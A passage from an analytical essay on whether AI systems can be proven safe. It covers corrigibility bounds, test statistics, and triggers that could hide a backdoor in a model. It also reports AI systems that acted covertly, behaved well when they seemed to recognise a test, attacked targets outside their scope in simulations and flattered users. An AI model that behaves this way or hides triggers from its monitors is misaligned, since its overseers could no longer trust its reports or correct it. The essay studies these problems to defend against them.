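Task reward has a fixed upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower-weighted score can make up for a violation on a higher-weighted one. In an invented example, the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task reward runs from −1 to 1. A lie lowers the total by 8 points, because the truthfulness score, which has weight 4, drops from 1 to −1. The lie can gain at most 3 points on impact and 2 on the task, so the best policy never lies. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights the best policy in a one-round game always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone.

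Nayebi criticizes earlier proposals because they combine everything into a single utility, and because unlimited task reward can outweigh any finite penalty for resisting shutdown. Nayebi's weighted sum is also a single number, but it works because task reward is capped and the safety scores measure the right things.

Developers would have to train models to estimate those scores, and the estimates would contain errors. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant lies, skips approval or does something irreversible by $C\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in the assistant's planning plus four times the largest error in its learned objective, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example above, $C$ is at most about 2.3 if an irreversible step lowers the score by the full 3 points. To bring the bound below one in a thousand, $\varepsilon$ would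 then have to be below about 0.0004, although the objective can range from −20 to 12. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because it would also multiply the errors by ten.

The abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error on any possible history. The proof therefore assumes worst-case accuracy of the learned objective, which average-case training does not guarantee.

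Over several rounds the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon_\gamma \, C_\Delta \, \frac{1 - \gamma^{-T}}{1 - \gamma^{-1}}$$

where $\varepsilon_\gamma$ again combines the errors, $C_\Delta$ depends on the weights, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each round relative to the one before. The theorem also requires the gaps between the weights to exceed a threshold that rises with $\gamma$. Working through that condition shows that $\gamma$ has to be below 1/9, whatever the weights, since raising them raises the threshold too. The assistant must therefore care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. Even then the last factor explodes. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten rounds, it is about 1.1 billion.

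The multi-round guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that plans over many steps. For future work, Nayebi mentions widening the gaps as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but wider gaps would not be enough under this theorem's conditions.

Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and usefulness are independent. An assistant can defer perfectly and still do harm on average if its overseer approves bad actions. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the assistant off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and that stopping is not harmful on average.

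### Who gives advice, and whether a safe choice exists

| Model | Judge or adviser | Safe choice it assumes | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's hardening loop | An oracle that judges transcripts before real episodes | A policy that avoids catastrophe whatever happens | An exhaustive search |
| Bandits with catastrophes | A simulation or overseers who reveal the risk of a choice | An arm with no risk | Useful estimates of the danger |
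| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor available at the moment of decision | The mentor's own action | A learnable mentor and transfer between similar inputs |
| Online imitation (Cohen and colleagues) | A demonstrator available at the moment of decision | The demonstrator's own action | The true demonstrator is among the candidates |
| Ranked objectives (Nayebi) | A human with a working off switch | Waiting for approval | Accurate safety scores on every history |

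Some such assumption is unavoidable. In an example that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Exploring risks permanent low reward, but an agent that tries neither action may miss the high reward. Plaut and colleagues sort existing solutions into three groups, which assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent knows enough about safety in advance, or that it can get help.

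Help is the hardest of these to arrange for a system more capable than people. Christiano wanted the judge of a powerful system to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system. In the ask-for-help theorems, the mentor can be imperfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. This is close to the combined argument, in which people keep the system safe while it gains skill through learning, though Kosoy's result assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

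Help also has to arrive in time. Christiano's oracle runs only before the episode, but mentors and demonstrators have to respond during it. A surgeon might be able to take over from a surgical robot within seconds, but that would be too slow when a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

An agent could also do nothing instead of asking a mentor for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Abstaining is harmless for a chatbot but may be fatal for a car on a motorway. In the ask-for-help model, the safe choice is whatever the mentor would do, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

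The narrower property in the combined argument has the advantage that a system can satisfy it even in the environments Shah worried about, where every action ends badly. For example, a power-grid controller that cannot prevent a blackout can still avoid lying to its operators about what it did.

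## Guaranteeing the worst-case property on every input

The combined argument assumes that the system never behaves unacceptably on any input it could meet. In the formal models, a trustworthy adviser provides something like this guarantee, but the developers of a large neural network may not have such an adviser. They can easily run the system a great many times and check whether it ever breaks a clear rule.

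### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in all $M$ trials and will make $N$ decisions in use. Assume for now that the trials are like real use and that the system has the same unknown probability $q$ of misbehaving every time. A tester with no idea what $q$ is might use a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

For a given $q$, the chance of $M$ acceptable trials in a row is $(1-q)^M$. Averaged over all values of $q$, that comes to $1/(M+1)$. The chance of $M+N$ acceptable results in a row is $1/(M+N+1)$ by the same reasoning. Dividing this by $1/(M+1)$ gives the chance that a system with a clean record stays clean, so

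$$P(\text{at least one violation}) = 1 - \frac{M+1}{M+N+1} = \frac{N}{M+N+1}$$

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the same formula. When $N = M$, meaning the system has passed as many trials as it will ever make decisions, the probability that it misbehaves at least once is almost exactly one half.

The table shows the result for the invented example of 100 million decisions. The last column is for a setting where people can withstand two violations and only the third is disastrous.

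| Acceptable trials | Chance of at least one violation | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 100 million | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 billion | 9.1% | 0.075% |
| 100 billion | 0.1% | about one in a billion |

Reaching the probability of 0.001 used in the earlier expected-loss calculation takes about 100 billion clean trials, or a thousand for every decision the system will make. Tolerating two violations cuts this to roughly a billion. In general, if a disaster takes $d$ violations, the chance of disaster is about the chance of one violation raised to the power $d$. This chance is far smaller still if the violations must be consecutive. With a billion clean trials, the chance of two in a row is well below one in a billion.

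These improvements assume that one violation does not make the next more likely. This assumption is reasonable for random lapses but not for a system that uses its first violation to switch off the monitoring. Hubinger suggests that training during deployment might raise the number of violations people can withstand, though he expects some actions would still be impossible to recover from.

A uniform prior is also pessimistic, because it gives a system that misbehaves half the time the same weight as one that almost never does. If the tester instead spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude of the violation rate, from a violation on every decision down to one in a trillion, 100 million clean trials leave about an 8% chance of a violation in the next 100 million. Giving substantial weight to the possibility that the system never misbehaves would lower that chance much further, but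 most of the confidence would then come from what the tester believed before the test.

A deceptively aligned system might choose $q$ for itself. Suppose it cannot tell trials from real use, and wants to get through the trials and then misbehave at least once. Its chance of managing both is

$$(1-q)^M \left[1 - (1-q)^N\right]$$

which is largest when $(1-q)^N = M/(M+N)$. If such a system survives testing, it goes on to misbehave with probability $N/(M+N)$, almost the same as under the uniform prior. With equal numbers of trials and decisions, testers catch it half the time and its plan works one time in four. With ten decisions for every trial the plan works about 72% of the time. So the uniform prior, which is too gloomy about an ordinary system, is about right for this one.

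### Inputs that no tester can produce

A system that can tell trials from real use can misbehave without risking being caught in a trial. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, and finding them is beyond any known practical method, but a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them. Christiano imagined a system that behaves well until the two primes appear in its input, and badly after that. No tester can construct that input, even one who understands exactly what the system is doing. If somebody factors the number and publishes the answer, the primes could then appear in the system's inputs.

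The example is contrived, but any condition that is easier to recognise than to fake will work as a trigger. Hubinger mentions the date, since a model trained on web text could wait for text from the year 2030. He also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unsolved, so testers could not even show that a triggering input exists.

Ziegler and colleagues give another contrived example, a system that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input (a kind of fingerprint computed from the text) begins with 80 zero bits. An adversary who found this rule inside the network would know that the system was unacceptable but could not produce an input that causes a failure. The paper describes such inputs as common enough to occur in a large deployment, but this seems wrong, because only about one input in $10^{24}$ would qualify. With 30 zero bits, about one input in a billion would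 qualify, but an adversary who knew the rule could quickly find one. RSA-2048 is a better example because a single publication could expose the system to the trigger, with no need for chance.

Tests can also be misleading when a system is not planning anything. Hubinger's post describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had longer to think or learned more about its situation. An overseer who looked for misbehaviour in its present state would find nothing, and so would also have to work out what the model would do in circumstances it has not yet met.

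### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

Christiano suggested three ways to do better than ordinary testing. All of them work best with an overseer considerably more capable than the system in training. He hoped to build one by "amplification", in which people work with many copies of the system. He thought such an overseer could recognise a malign failure from an input and the system's output. The remaining task would be to find a system that never fails this way.

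Adversarial training can miss failures because a system will run in the world for longer than any adversary can search. In Christiano's example, finding a system's $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so a year of searching finds about 24 failures and a thousand years finds about 34. He proposed making the adversary's job easier, for example by letting it look inside the network, or by counting it as a success if the system thinks in a way that could lead to catastrophe in other situations. The adversary might also control some of the network's internal computation directly, but with too much control it could make even a safe system fail.

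Verification aims to prove that no input makes the system misbehave. One technique computes bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. For example, if a toy network outputs $2a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from 0 to 1, the output must lie between −1 and 2. If only outputs above 3 are dangerous, this one calculation proves the network safe for infinitely many inputs. The method can raise false alarms, however, because the bounds can be too wide. If a network computes $a - a$, the method gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. In a large network, these overestimates can build up until the ranges rule out nothing.

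The other difficulty is deciding what to prove. No one has a formula for "deceives its overseers" that a verifier could use. Christiano's suggestions include training a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer's judgement and proving that the fast system never does anything the slow model would reject. This moves the problem to the slow model, which he thought might make it easier because that model does not have to be fast enough for everyday use. He did not think any of his suggestions was satisfactory on its own.

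Transparency means understanding what goes on inside the network. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve maths problems and can observe only the humans' behaviour. The humans solve every problem, so the aliens conclude that humans always will. If the aliens could read minds, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape.

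He thought malign failures would be easier to find this way than mistakes. A system has to use its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal competently, and training produces intelligence only in parts of the network that do something during training. So the parts behind a malign failure should already be active on ordinary training data, where researchers can study them. He also warned against training repeatedly on whatever the tools find, since this could remove the failures people understand and leave the ones they don't. He thought developers who felt at all unsure of their methods should seriously rework the project if they discovered one potential catastrophe.

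Shah doubted that these methods would provide guarantees. An adversary has to find every way the system could fail, since a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe, and even a successful search would be hard to recognise as complete. He thought verification would fail for lack of a specification. Using a slow model of the overseer might work in theory, but he expected a worst-case proof to need orders of magnitude more calls to that model than training did. He thought transparency would add safety but not guarantee it, because researchers probably cannot show that their tools reveal every failure in a form they understand.

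Christiano replied that the resources needed for verification depend on the property. If nearly every network has another one close by that satisfies the property, and the skill being trained takes up almost all of the network's capacity, then verification might add little to the resources needed for training. Shah agreed that his objection did not hold in every case. Christiano's argument is the strongest reason for making the worst-case property so narrow, and it applies better to a rule against deceiving overseers than to a rule against causing accidents.

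Shah at first took Christiano's point about transparency to be that a system cannot act intelligently outside its training data. Christiano explained that he meant only that the intelligent parts must have done something during training. Shah found this clearer, but his worry about guarantees still stands, because we could know that those parts run during training yet be far from able to interpret them.

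### Describing a bad situation instead of producing one

Relaxed adversarial training is meant to handle cases like RSA-2048. It lets the adversary describe an input that would make the system fail, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one. The overseer then judges whether the system would behave unacceptably on such an input. Hubinger, following Christiano, calls this kind of description a pseudo-input.

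Hubinger gives two requirements from Christiano. A good system must easily be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description of inputs, and the adversary must easily be able to find a description on which a bad system fails. Permitting every description would violate the first requirement, because any system, even a good one, fails on "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone." Christiano's version therefore had to ban descriptions of that kind.

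Hubinger preferred to allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. If $\alpha$ is a description, his estimate of the risk is

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

and training penalises the system by this amount. With invented numbers, suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in the system's inputs during its working life, and a 90% chance that the system would then misbehave. The penalty is 0.009, nine times the whole risk allowed in the running example, and nobody has had to factor anything. The description about wanting to kill everyone does no harm here, because the overseer can assign it a tiny probability for a good system.

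Taking the maximum can understate the risk. If a system has ten unrelated triggers that each add 0.0005 to the risk, the true risk is about 0.005, but the penalty is 0.0005 unless the adversary describes all ten together.

Most of the difficulty has moved to the overseer, who has to estimate how a system would behave on inputs that nobody can show it. Hubinger wanted the overseer to be an amplified version of the system, which should then know about any trigger the system knows about. That raises the question of why an overseer built from a bad system would be good. He suggests using an older version that developers already trust, and checking often enough that the new version never gets far enough ahead to fool it. (Whether the property survives each round of training is a separate premise.)

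The overseer can remain uncertain about a system until it has seen enough of the system's workings to be sure that it would notice a problem. It does not have to prove that a bad system is bad, because an opaque system fails by default. This makes bad systems much easier to reject, but opaque good systems fail too. The method therefore needs a system that performs well, is not too hard to find by training, and can be understood well enough to show that it is safe. Hubinger regards this as the most critical condition, and thinks that his approach has little chance of working without a suitable transparency method, which his post does not supply.

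A commenter objected that training against the overseer's judgement might produce a system that merely appears acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. But he argued that the judgement has to work only before the system becomes deceptive, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, where training exploits flaws in the signal, with no intelligent opponent involved yet. He hoped to reduce this by enforcing some easily checked condition that rules out deception, such as myopia. His answer depends on catching the shift to deception early, and the RSA example shows that the system's behaviour may not reveal it at all.

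### A small hidden share of the reasoning

A critic of Christiano's research agenda described a hypothetical system that devotes 99% of its thinking to doing exactly what a corrigible system would do, and 1% to working out whether it is safe to turn on its overseers. The critic argued that the system could hide that 1% in so many ways that only a complete understanding of the network would reveal it, and that present methods are far from providing such an understanding.

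Christiano disputed the word "complete". An adversary that shares the system's internal machinery could use the same 1% to identify the situations in which the system would turn against its operators. If the system actively disguised its reasoning, the disguising would be something to look for. If it did not, the reasoning would be hidden only by gradient descent, which preserves such reasoning only where it is tied to machinery that helps the system do well in training. That connection should give researchers a starting point for finding it.

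The critic also asked whether training would remove the hidden 1% anyway, since a system that put all its effort into the task should score slightly higher. Christiano did not think this would be enough by itself, though it might help the other methods.

On his account, the adversary must be much more likely to find a problematic input than one is to come up in deployment, and how much more likely depends on how often training produces bad systems. For example, an adversary might catch 99% of systems that have a hidden trigger. If training gives one system in ten such a trigger, a system that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having one. If training gives nine in ten a trigger, the chance is about 8%, and nobody knows which of these hypothetical rates is closer to the truth.

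Christiano's reply seems to meaningfully weaken the claim that the problem is hopeless, but it replaces a guarantee on every input with a probability that depends on two numbers nobody can yet measure.

### Redwood Research's injury experiment

In its 2022 experiment with injuries in fiction, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made an early attempt to reach very high reliability through adversarial training. The classifier, a small language model with 304 million parameters, scored each sentence for injury, and the system replaced any sentence that scored too high.

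Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 passages labelled by contractors. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding what they found to the training data each time. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand to fool it. In the second, GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased the successful ones to make 12,514 more. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. For the final test, the team held the size of the training set constant, so that any improvement would come from better examples rather than more of them.

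The team also set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence that the classifier scored above roughly 0.2%. This discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality.

In the longer preprint, Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the filter reduced injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003% before adversarial training, and to 0.002% afterwards. Each estimate rests on only two misses, so the difference between them means little. At the lower rate, 100 million stories would include about 2,200 injuries. The running example requires a rate about two million times lower.

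The final classifier took twice as long to fool and resisted most attacks that had worked against earlier versions. Attacks designed against it worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

Later checks were less encouraging. A team member used the tool to write a blatantly injurious passage in about 40 minutes, and the final classifier scored it at 0.10%, under its strict threshold. The team also found that the classifier had not properly learned its own adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held back for validation, although contractors had labelled most passages of this type as injurious. The team publicly regretted the positive tone of its first announcement and suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to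 recognise its attackers' style.

The experiment is poor evidence against the premise, as the team recognised. The classifier was small, most attacks were borderline cases, and the developers updated it only a few times. Most importantly, its failures were mistakes, since a model can miss an injury just by misunderstanding a sentence. Deceiving an overseer takes skill, so a system might avoid it much more easily. The experiment does show that an earnest attempt on an easy task fell far short of the required reliability.

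### Estimates and test results from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have since tried to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how likely very small language models were to produce a particular word on inputs from a precisely defined distribution. They chose words with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000, low enough to make the test difficult but high enough to check the estimates by brute force.

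One approach, importance sampling, favors inputs that make the rare word more likely and then corrects for the bias. If an input is drawn 1,000 times more often than it should be, each occurrence of the word on that input counts a thousandth as much. Another approach fits a curve to the network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the extremes. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than drawing inputs at random.

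The better method has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, so it would fail if finding them required breaking RSA-2048. Extrapolation does not need to find such inputs, which makes it more promising in principle for hidden triggers. Both methods need an exact description of the inputs, and no developer has one for the real world.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies larger models and more realistic misbehaviour, including power-seeking choices. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a bad response to each of many queries. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they could forecast the worst cases in samples up to a thousand times larger, which would cover the step from 100,000 tests to 100 million decisions. The forecast improves on the $N/(M+N+1)$ calculation but keeps its main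 assumption, that later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to train models out of covert action, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how they taught two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles against covert action before acting. In tests across more than 180 environments that differed from those in training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

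A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is an achievement, and better evidence of generalisation than Redwood had, but it is far from a worst-case property. The researchers did choose the environments to provoke misbehaviour, though, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often when it showed awareness of a possible test and more often when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests. This is a mild, measurable version of the problem with RSA-2048, and it can arise without a secret trigger.

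The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber-safety filters switched off. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Although these figures come from one kind of scenario and do not predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use, they are evidence against the hope that such behaviour will disappear as models improve. The rate might well be lower with the filters on, but the developers would then need evidence that the filters never fail, which is the same problem Redwood had.

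Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. One violation is enough to refute a claim about every input. If the model had stayed in scope throughout, it would have been much harder to establish whether it would do so on every input, since a model that recognises a test can pass it for the wrong reason.

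## Correcting ordinary mistakes by continued training

A system that never crossed a bright line would still make ordinary mistakes, and the combined argument relies on continued training to remove them before the harm adds up. Christiano stated this premise most precisely in 2021, in his account of the low-stakes setting. He considered online training, which continues during deployment and uses the system's most recent decisions. He argued that if the training signal is accurate, a system trained this way will do nearly as well in total as an aligned one.

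### The cost of a single decision

The system receives inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and produces outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Christiano defines $U_t(y)$ as the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned system makes every later decision. The most expected utility that one decision can lose is $\rho$, the largest possible gap between $U_t(y)$ and $U_t(y')$ for any two outputs. The latency $k$ is the number of decisions made before training can respond, so data from step $t$ can influence the system from step $t+k$ onwards.

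Stakes are low when $\rho k$, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Measuring a decision's cost as if an aligned system made all later decisions correctly assigns the cost of a disaster to the decision that makes it unavoidable. Suppose a disaster takes 100 steps, each harmless without the others. The first 99 have zero cost, because an aligned system would never take the last one. The hundredth has the full cost of the disaster, so $\rho$ is enormous and the setting is not low-stakes, even though each step looks trivial.

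Christiano aims to keep the total loss relative to an aligned system within a constant times $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs.

### Why the loss grows only with the square root of T

Assume for now that the trainers have a perfect signal, meaning that they can compute $U_t(y)$ exactly, and that $k = 1$. Let $y^*_t$ be what the aligned comparison system would do in the situation that has actually arisen at step $t$. Then

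$$U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$$

because both sides describe the same history, with the real system's decisions up to step $t$ and aligned decisions afterwards. The regret is the value of aligned decisions throughout, $U_1(y^*_1)$, minus the value actually achieved, $U_T(y_T)$. With the equation above, everything in between cancels, and

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t) \,\right]$$

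For example, suppose that three aligned decisions would be worth 100. The system's first decision lowers the prospect to 97, the second leaves it there, and the third lowers it to 92. The regret of 8 is the sum of the shortfalls on each decision, 3, 0 and 5. Training can therefore reduce the loss over the system's whole life by working on one decision at a time. No shortfall exceeds $\rho$, so the regret cannot exceed $\rho T$, even if nobody trains the system.

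Training improves on $\rho T$ through a standard argument about gradient descent. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the shortfall on decision $t$ of a system with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the aligned comparison system. After each decision, training moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t - \eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of $\ell_t$. The squared distance to $\theta^*$ becomes

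$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta^* \rVert^2 = \lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*) + \eta^2 \lVert g_t \rVert^2$$

If the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, then

$$\ell_t(\theta_t) - \ell_t(\theta^*) \le g_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*)$$

So whenever the system does worse than the aligned one, the update pulls it closer to $\theta^*$ in proportion to the shortfall, apart from the small last term. The distance cannot fall below zero, which limits how much shortfall there can be in total. If the parameters start at a distance of at most $D$ and no gradient is larger than $G$, adding up all the steps gives

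$$\text{regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2 T}{2}$$

and the step size $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ turns the right-hand side into $DG\sqrt{T}$. Shrinking all the costs by some factor shrinks the gradients by the same factor, so the bound is a constant times $\rho\sqrt{T}$.

Christiano worked through only $k = 1$ and thought longer delays were basically the same. One way to include them is to treat every $k$ decisions as one decision with a loss of up to $\rho k$. There are $T/k$ of these, so the bound becomes $\rho k \sqrt{T/k}$ up to a constant, which is smaller than his $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$.

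The derivation does not assume that later inputs resemble earlier ones, so a shift in inputs does little harm in the low-stakes setting. Each bad decision after the shift does at most $\rho$ of harm and also supplies data for correcting the next ones. Developers do not have to anticipate tricky inputs, since they train on the ones that turn up.

A single fixed $\theta^*$ has to handle both the old inputs and the new, whereas Christiano's comparison system changes over time, staying about as capable as the system in training. He expected similar methods to work for a changing comparison system. He said he would also be satisfied with a comparison to the most competent aligned system at the end of training, though he thought that version would be harder to prove.

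In the invented example, 100 million decisions share a total value of 1, and a badly adapted system wastes a tenth of each decision's share. That makes $\rho$ equal to $10^{-9}$. With a latency of 1,000 decisions, and with the unknown constant set to 1,

$$\rho k \sqrt{T} = 10^{-9} \times 10^3 \times 10^4 = 0.01$$

which matches the loss from acceptable mistakes in the earlier expected-loss calculation. Without any training, the loss could reach $\rho T = 0.1$. The tighter version of the bound gives about 0.0003.

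The constant may be large. It depends on how far the parameters have to move, which nobody knows for a network with billions of them. It also depends on how noisy the gradient estimates are. In reinforcement learning, the trainers see a reward only for the output the system tried and have to estimate the gradient from that.

### Latency in a large fleet

Latency is measured in decisions rather than hours, so a developer who runs more copies of a system raises $k$ without changing the model or the training schedule.

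About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Suppose each made 100 decisions an hour and Anthropic retrained them daily (both figures are invented). Then

$$k = 30{,}000 \times 100 \times 24 = 7.2 \times 10^7$$

and $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ comes to 720, or 720 times everything at stake. The bound is useless here, because the loss could not exceed 0.1 even with no training. The tighter version gives 0.085, which is hardly an improvement on 0.1. Such a fleet would get through all 100 million decisions in about 33 hours, so daily retraining would happen only once.

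The invented rate is close to the real one. Soni reports more than a billion decisions in August, or about 45 per agent per hour. At that rate, $k$ would be about 32 million, and the bound would still be 320 times the total.

The tighter bound is more encouraging over a longer period. Dividing $\rho k\sqrt{T/k}$ by the worst possible loss, $\rho T$, gives $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n = T/k$ is the number of updates, so the size of the fleet cancels out. After a year of daily updates, the bound is about 5% of the worst possible loss. Christiano's looser bound would need 72 million daily updates, or nearly 200,000 years, to guarantee any improvement over no training.

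But 5% of the worst possible loss is reassuring only if the value at stake grows with the number of decisions. Suppose each decision can destroy a billionth of a fixed total, such as a company's whole worth. For a fleet that makes 26 billion decisions a year, the worst possible loss is then 26 times that total, and 5% of it is still 1.3 times the total.

Christiano said that if developers' own methods raise the stakes, the developers have to deal with that and cannot assume it away. Fleet size seems to be a choice of this kind, since a thousand copies of an accounting agent might satisfy the low-stakes assumption where a million would not.

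Developers can also stop some mistakes without waiting for training. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a monitor that checks every action of Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and that blocked about one in 47,000 actions in August. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Retraining still has to correct the mistakes that the monitor misses, and people read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts in which they might find them.

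### How often developers retrain deployed models

Some companies train continuously on live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model named Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), so $k$ is about 25 to 33 million.

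The reward depends on whether users accept a suggestion. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth showing exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Here the latency is large but the stakes are low. Even if each of the 33 million requests between updates produced a bad suggestion that wasted one second, Cursor's users would together lose about a year of time.

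In March 2026 the company extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, because the signal is noisy and training needs large batches. This is a reason to doubt that the constant in the bound is close to 1. The latency may also grow. Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, and users may then return only every few hours or less often.

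Such schedules are rare. Jain says most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic does not change a model's parameters after release, and gives any updated version a new name.

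The table shows the tighter bound for a year of use on different schedules, again with the constant set to 1.

| Schedule | Updates a year | Bound as a share of the worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every two hours (Cursor Tab) | 4,380 | 1.5% |
| Every five hours (Composer) | 1,752 | 2.4% |
| Daily (the invented fleet) | 365 | 5.2% |
| Five times a year (GPT-4o) | 5 | 45% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic about a single change in conditions. A major update involves far more training than one small step, so the model may adapt fully the next time its developer retrains it. But it will keep making the mistake until then, which could be up to ten weeks.

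A developer can also withdraw a bad version. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI started releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, much less than the usual gap between updates. Restoring an old version works when an update caused the fault, as this one did, partly by adding a reward based on users' ratings. It does not help when the world has changed and the old version is just as badly adapted.

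### The convexity objection

The derivation needs convexity only for the inequality that compares the shortfall with the gradient. Neural network losses, unlike convex ones, can have separate valleys, so gradient descent can settle in a shallow valley while a deeper one lies elsewhere. At the bottom of the shallow valley, the gradient is zero, so the inequality would imply that the system does as well as the aligned one, when it actually does worse. Training no longer changes the system, so the same shortfall recurs on every decision and the regret grows in proportion to $T$.

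Christiano acknowledged that researchers usually can't prove much of interest about gradient descent on neural networks. He replied that its failures hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He added that anyone with a satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. That explanation would supply most of what the bound needs. He was prepared to change his mind if experiments contradicted the theory, but those he knew of in 2021 broadly fit it.

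The reply seems reasonable for ordinary skills. It is weaker for a system already in use, because continued training starts from the system's current parameters. Gradient descent might be unable to reach a good system from those parameters, even if it could find one from a fresh start.

Cursor's results fit Christiano's expectation as far as they go. They show that a new version beat an old one, whereas regret is measured against an aligned system that nobody has. Jackson and colleagues also test each new version before releasing it, because an update can turn out worse in unexpected ways. One reader of Christiano's post later concluded that existing techniques were good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved, though without anything close to a formal proof. For products whose users react within the hour, that may be nearly right. It is much less clear for decisions whose results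 take years to appear, where Christiano himself settled for doing as well as an aligned system in expectation. (Errors in the signal are the subject of the next premise.)

### Exploration hacking

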